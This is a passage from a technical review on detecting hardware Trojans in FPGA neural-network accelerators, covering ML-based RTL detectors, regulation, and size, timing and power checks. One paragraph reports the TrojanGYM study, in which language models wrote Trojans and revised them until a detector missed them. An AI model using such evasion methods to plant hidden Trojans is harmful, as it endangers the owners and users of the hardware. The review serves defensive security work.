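Researchers have also trained software to recognize Trojans in RTL. It needs no clean reference design or test images, so it would suit a customer who receives only a block's Verilog. Language models have led to much more research in this area. Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2025) counted 21 publications on language models for hardware design and security in 2023 and about 250 in 2025, in *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security*.

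*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model already trained on hardware code to convert each Verilog module, and each line in it, into a long list of numbers. A second program compresses the list to 128 numbers, from which a classifier made of decision trees predicts whether the module or line belongs to a Trojan.

TrojanLoC reached an F1 score of 0.99 for detecting altered modules in a test on 4,407 modules. GPT-4o scored 0.96 when simply asked whether a module contained a Trojan. For individual lines, TrojanLoC's best versions scored 0.88 to 0.89. Xiao and colleagues report that the malicious lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3% to 5%, which would leave an auditor 600 to 1,000 lines to read in a file of 20,000.

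These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on a real accelerator. GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans for training and testing, so the classifier may have learned GPT-4.1's coding style. Xiao and colleagues made four altered versions of each clean design, and they don't report keeping each design's versions together when they divided the data. The designs come from public code and teaching material, and the modules average only about 110 lines. RTL from an HLS compiler is much longer and looks different.

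About 80% of the modules in the collection contain a Trojan, which also understates the importance of false alarms. Judging by the published scores, TrojanLoC flagged about one clean module in 25. At that rate, an accelerator with 200 clean modules would produce about eight false alarms.

An attacker can also test a Trojan against a detector before using it. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They had four language models add Trojans to a small memory, an AES encryption unit, a serial port and a RISC-V processor. The detector combined four neural networks that analyse how data flows through the RTL. When the detector caught a Trojan, the model that wrote it could revise it, with up to four attempts in all.

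On the first attempt, an average of 12.5% of the Trojans went undetected. After four attempts, 36% of the 64 Trojans had gone undetected. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, got 11 of its 16 (68.75%) past the detector.

Sreekumar and colleagues describe the remaining 64% as the detection rate, which overstates the detector's performance. About 40% of the Trojans failed because the altered design didn't compile or pass its functional tests. Of the designs that worked, about 60% escaped detection. Twelve of Opus 4.5's sixteen designs worked, and the detector caught only one of them. Newer language models have overtaken Opus 4.5, and an attacker using one might do even better.

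Sreekumar and colleagues didn't test TrojanLoC, which analyses the text of the code instead of a graph, so its resistance to adapted Trojans is unknown. Until someone measures it, an auditor can reasonably use such a tool to decide which lines to read first. A clean result is weak evidence that the code has no Trojan, because a careful attacker would have revised the Trojan until the tool missed it.

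### Official guidance and legal duties

The most detailed official guidance on trusting FPGAs comes from the US Department of Defense. Since 2022, the National Security Agency has published guides for the department's Joint Federated Assurance Center. They define three levels of assurance, and a programme chooses one according to how much harm a failure would cause. The threats they cover include altered design software, compromised circuit blocks from other companies and a substituted configuration file. The guides are written for defence systems, so commercial builders don't have to follow them, but they can still use them as a checklist.

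The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act creates legal duties for companies that sell products containing software or digital hardware. It would normally cover an industrial inspection camera with an FPGA. Cars, medical devices and aircraft equipment are largely exempt because they have their own rules.

The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must also report severe incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product. So a camera maker that found an altered copy of FINN on its build server would probably have to report it.

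Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must design their products to meet basic security requirements and take due care when they use components from other companies, which would include a bought-in accelerator block. The Act doesn't require a bit-exact comparison or set a number of test images, so the manufacturer has to decide how much testing is enough and be able to justify that decision.

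## Checking the finished accelerator by its size, timing and power

A Trojan that no test image triggers still takes up LUTs and flip-flops, may delay the results by a few clock cycles, and draws some power even while inactive. An owner could look for these side effects instead of wrong outputs, without having to guess the trigger. This only works if the side effects are larger than the ordinary differences between clean accelerators.

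### How much the altered designs grew

Most of the published Trojans are small. The Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues put into AMD's DPU made the circuit 0.24% larger, and Hou and colleagues' Trojan added 228 LUTs to an accelerator of 84,350 LUTs. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six Trojans that use at most 136 LUTs each. They gradually corrupt the weights of a small CNN and can reduce its accuracy to 15.2%.

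| Study and accelerator | Altered part | LUTs | Flip-flops | BRAMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues, DPU | Load engine | +0.24% (whole circuit) | not given separately | not given separately |
| Hou and colleagues, own design | Multiplexers | +0.27% | not given | not given |
| *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, LeNet-5 | Stored weights | up to about +0.30% | not given | not given |
| Ahmed and colleagues, MNIST network | Last layer | +6.2% to +6.7% | +7.2% to +7.5% | 0 to +6.9% |
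| Ahmed and colleagues, CIFAR-10 network | Last layer | +0.8% to +2.5% | +2.2% to +4.0% | 0 to +1.0% |
| Odetola and Hasan, LeNet | Convolution 1 | +0.6% | +1.5% | 0 |
| | Pooling 1 | +0.3% | +0.8% | 0 |
| | Convolution 2 | +2.4% | +0.8% | +26% |
| | Pooling 2 | +0.6% | +1.7% | 0 |
| | Convolution 3 | −34% | −41% | +285% |
| Odetola and Hasan, LeNet-3D | Convolution 1 | +1.8% | +1.8% | 0 |
| | Pooling 1 | +1.2% | +1.8% | 0 |
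| | Convolution 2 | −0.8% | −1.9% | +34% |
| | Pooling 2 | +1.9% | +3.2% | 0 |
| | Convolution 3 | −59% | −75% | +169% |

The table's percentages for LeNet's second pooling layer come from the published LUT and flip-flop counts, because the paper repeats the first pooling layer's percentages for the second. The 3.2% for LeNet-3D is higher than the 2.36% that Odetola and Hasan give in their text as the largest increase.

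Ahmed and colleagues note that their Trojan's relative size falls as the network gets deeper. This is partly because the whole circuit is larger, but the Trojan itself also took fewer LUTs, with 850 to 922 in the MNIST network and only 211 to 248 for five of the six variants in the CIFAR-10 network. Both networks end in ten logits, so the difference may come from how each network's last layer is folded.

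An unexplained drop in LUTs can be as suspicious as a rise, so an owner who looked only for an oversized circuit would have missed some of these Trojans. When Odetola and Hasan altered LeNet's third convolution, the design used a third fewer LUTs and almost four times as much BRAM. Shuffling the weight channels apparently made the HLS compiler move the layer's weights out of the logic and into memory. The layer has 120 channels, and the altered design has exactly 120 more BRAMs than the clean one. In LeNet-3D, altering the layer with 100 channels added 100 BRAMs, and altering the one with 20 channels added 20.

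The paper lists 780,700 LUTs for the LeNet design with the altered third convolution, supposedly 34% less than the original 118,500. A 34% reduction would give about 78,000, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Even the original design needs more than twice the 53,200 LUTs on the chip Odetola and Hasan name. Their LeNet figures are probably estimates from the HLS compiler, and a finished circuit could differ from those estimates by more than most of these Trojans add.

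### How much clean designs differ from each other

Whether a 0.3% or even 2.5% difference in size is noticeable depends on how much the size varies without tampering. It can change when an engineer builds the same accelerator with a newer compiler or different place-and-route settings. Intel's tool accepts a seed, a number that changes where placement starts. AMD's has directives, preset strategies that might, for instance, favour speed over area. The tool may then copy a register to shorten a wire, or merge two small functions into one LUT, which changes the register and LUT counts.

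None of the four groups that published a full comparison measured how much clean builds of the same accelerator differ from each other. Ahmed, Hou, Warnecke and Odetola and their colleagues each list one clean build per accelerator and compare the altered builds with it. Without a second clean build, a reader can't tell how much of a 0.27% increase comes from the Trojan.

The CIFAR-10 builds in *FINN-Tro* happen to show some of the variation. The two variants that add to the class 3 logit differ only in whether the trigger is periodic or persistent. In the MNIST network, the two versions differ by 4 LUTs, so the choice of trigger barely affects the design's size. In the CIFAR-10 network, they differ by 424 LUTs and 569 flip-flops, and the larger version uses one fewer BRAM. The tools probably built some queue or memory differently. The 424-LUT difference is about twice the 211 LUTs that the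 smaller version adds to the clean design.

This is only one pair of builds, and both contain a Trojan, so it is weak evidence of how often clean builds differ that much. But an owner who allowed for a difference of 424 LUTs would accept five of the six altered CIFAR-10 accelerators.

The variation matters much less to an owner who can repeat the build exactly. AMD's tools normally produce the same circuit from the same files, version and settings, so a difference of even one LUT would need an explanation. That owner can also compare the netlists directly, which reveals more than a LUT count, so the count is most useful as a quick first check, preferably module by module. The Trojan in *FINN-Tro* is entirely inside the last MVAU, where a few hundred extra LUTs should stand out more than in a total of 25,465.

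Size is harder to check for a customer who can't repeat the build. The supplier may have used a coding style that the customer wouldn't expect, which can change the LUT count more than tenfold, as it did for a filter that Bouaziz and colleagues built. A customer who receives only a bitstream has only whatever LUT count the supplier reports. Adding protection also changes the size. The circuit that Hou and colleagues designed to detect their Trojan takes 484 LUTs, more than twice as many as the Trojan.

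### Counting clock cycles

Timing can be a more sensitive test than size, because a clean convolution goes through the same steps for every image and should always take the same number of cycles. When Odetola and Hasan altered the first convolution of LeNet-3D, the time per image rose from about 1,685,710 cycles to 1,685,730. At 100 MHz, 20 cycles last 0.2 microseconds, far too short for a software timer on the processor to detect. An RTL simulation shows the difference exactly and repeatably, because nothing else interferes with the timing. Their slowest variant added about 10,000 cycles, or 0.61%.

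On a board, the accelerator sometimes waits for the processor or the external memory, so the count can vary a little. The owner can reduce this variation by measuring inside the chip, from the first input value to the last output value, and taking the shortest of many runs.

Ahmed and colleagues timed batches of 1,000 images from outside the accelerator. The clean CIFAR-10 accelerator took 501.205 milliseconds, and four of the altered ones matched it to within 0.015 milliseconds. Holding back the logits should delay each result slightly, but this barely affects the time for a whole batch, so timing a single image to the clock cycle would be a better test.

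The persistent addition variant took 508.965 milliseconds, which is 1.5% longer, or about 776 cycles per image. The trigger can't explain this, because the other two persistent variants ran at normal speed. This build also has the 424 extra LUTs, so the tools may have changed more than the Trojan required. An owner who knew the expected time would have had a reason to investigate this build, though the malicious code itself may not have caused the delay.

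Some Trojans do not show up in the timing. The altered DPU needs no extra cycles, so a cycle count would not reveal its Trojan. Hou and colleagues kept their additions off the critical paths, which are the slowest routes through the circuit and set its maximum clock rate. A report of that rate would therefore not reveal the additions.

### Why total power is a poor guide

*FINN-Tro* lists lower power for ten of its 12 altered builds than for their clean counterparts, the same power for one and 3 milliwatts more for another, although the extra logic should increase power use. These figures appear to be estimates by the design software. The largest difference is 11 milliwatts, in a CIFAR-10 build that swaps two logits, although the paper's text says that all the builds stay within 9.

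The 11-milliwatt drop probably occurs because wiring and memory use differ slightly between builds, and these differences outweigh whatever power the Trojan adds. The drop is about 0.5% of the 2.085 watts that the clean CIFAR-10 design draws.

Other reported increases are similarly small. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* reports that its Trojans add less than 25 milliwatts. Hou and colleagues cite a Trojan called Int-Monitor that raised power by an average of 0.622% in one accelerator and 0.187% in another. A chip's power consumption can change by that much as it warms up. Measuring total power could reveal a Trojan built to waste energy, like the one by Pilato and colleagues, but probably none of the ones in the table.

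### Reading power over time

A LUT or flip-flop uses most of its energy when its output changes, so power consumption rises and falls with the work done in each clock cycle. A power trace records this variation as thousands of successive measurements. Two circuits with the same average power can have different traces, and a small addition that acts at a fixed moment might be visible in the trace even if it doesn't noticeably change the average.

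Nobody can see such a difference by eye in a noisy trace, so researchers use machine learning, for example by training a classifier on labelled traces from clean and altered circuits. *An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method* (2024) gives its models both how the power varies over time and which frequencies it contains, and reports higher accuracy than a baseline on the same traces. Frequencies could be useful for a CNN because an accelerator repeats its work for every image. The *FINN-Tro* payload that acts on every fifth image would repeat at a fifth of the image rate, or about 400 times a second on the CIFAR-10 network. However, the classifier needs examples of Trojans to train on, and may not recognize one that is unlike them.

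The other approach trains only on clean traces. In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe trained an autoencoder on clean traces from an AES encryption circuit on an FPGA. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each trace into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs traces well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so a large error is a sign of a Trojan. They tested the method on 40,000 traces, and the half that came from altered circuits had much larger errors.

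Their Trojan is easier to detect than most Trojans built for CNNs because it contains a ring oscillator, a loop of 11 LUTs that switches continuously once something in the AES circuit activates it. The image counter in *FINN-Tro* changes only about two bits in the roughly 50,000 cycles that each CIFAR-10 image takes, while all the other layers are also running. The extra queue for the logits switches more often than the counter, but still only briefly.

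Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Baltagi and others on using machine learning and power traces to find Trojans in AI accelerators, but they didn't try such a detector on their own builds. Their conclusion that the altered accelerators are hard to distinguish by power is based on total power, so a good detector might still find this Trojan in a power trace.

An auditor who has the netlist can instead examine how individual gates switch. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman, 2026) represents each gate as a node in a graph, described by its type, its connections and how often its output changes in simulation. Trojan gates tend to switch at unusual rates. The method found an average of 99.59% of the Trojan gates in 21 standard test circuits. But only 15% of the data was set aside for testing, and the published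 counts cover every gate in all 21 circuits, so the score seems to include circuits the network was trained on. The largest circuit has fewer than 10,000 gates, and none is a CNN accelerator.

### What power traces show about a FINN accelerator

The best evidence that a FINN accelerator's power consumption reveals its structure comes from an attack meant to steal designs. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) built eight versions of a five-layer digit classifier, combining four levels of folding with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. They ran the versions on a PYNQ-Z2 and tried to identify each one from its power consumption alone.

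Lomet and colleagues measured the power with a sensor made from the FPGA's own logic. It sends a signal down a chain of 128 latches and records how far the signal gets in one clock cycle. When the accelerator works harder, the supply voltage dips and the signal doesn't get as far. Each trace has about 129,000 measurements over 1.3 milliseconds, long enough to cover the slowest layer of the slowest version. They skipped the start of each run, when the first images are still filling the pipeline, because an attacker would be unlikely to catch that moment. They also left the board's processor running Linux, which added noise.

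They then subtracted the average from each trace, so total power did not affect the result. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced the remaining measurements to 40 numbers. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) used these numbers to identify the folding in 99.7% of cases and the bit width in about 94%. Averaging four traces raised the combined accuracy from 96.70% to 99.96%, even though every trace came from different images. Classifying one trace took 0.42 seconds.

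The folding is visible in the power trace because a layer with more multipliers finishes sooner, so its pattern repeats faster. An owner could use this to check that a delivered block has the intended folding.

The result for bit width is harder to interpret because the classifier was tested only on accelerators it had been trained on. Lomet and colleagues recorded 800 traces from each of the eight versions and used some for training and the rest for testing. The classifier may have learned features specific to those eight circuits rather than features common to 4-bit arithmetic. Testing it on a second build of each version, with different placement, would settle this. Recognizing a particular circuit would be more useful for detecting tampering, since a replaced bitstream would then look different.

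Their classifier would not detect a Trojan as it stands, because it can only assign an accelerator to one of eight known versions. It would probably label a 6-bit accelerator with a Trojan as an ordinary 6-bit accelerator. The eight versions also differ from one another far more than an altered design usually differs from a clean one. Each step in folding doubles the parallel work throughout the network, while the Trojan in *FINN-Tro* changes part of one layer. To look for Trojans, an owner would have to combine traces like these with a method that can reject unfamiliar ones, such as Sarker and Dofe's.

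### Where the clean trace comes from

All of these methods need some form of golden reference. Sarker and Dofe needed thousands of clean traces, and Lomet and colleagues needed labelled traces from every version they wanted to recognize. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a buyer has no clean version to compare with if the designer or supplier inserted the Trojan. Some researchers instead simulate a power profile from trusted RTL, but a customer with an encrypted block has no trusted RTL.

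Power comparisons are easier to interpret on an FPGA than on a custom chip, because the owner can load the clean and suspect bitstreams onto the same chip in turn and run the same images. No two chips draw exactly the same power, so comparing a suspect custom chip with a clean one mixes the effect of a Trojan with manufacturing differences. The reference set should include several clean builds with different placement, or the detector may flag every harmless rebuild.

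But an owner who has a clean bitstream can usually compare files or logits, which is easier and more precise. Power traces make more sense for devices already in use. The owner can record traces when a device passes its other checks and repeat the measurement at each service. If someone has since loaded a different circuit, the traces may change even if the board's software has been altered to report the correct hash. The measurement should come from a probe on the board's power supply, because a sensor inside the FPGA is part of the bitstream and can be replaced along with it.
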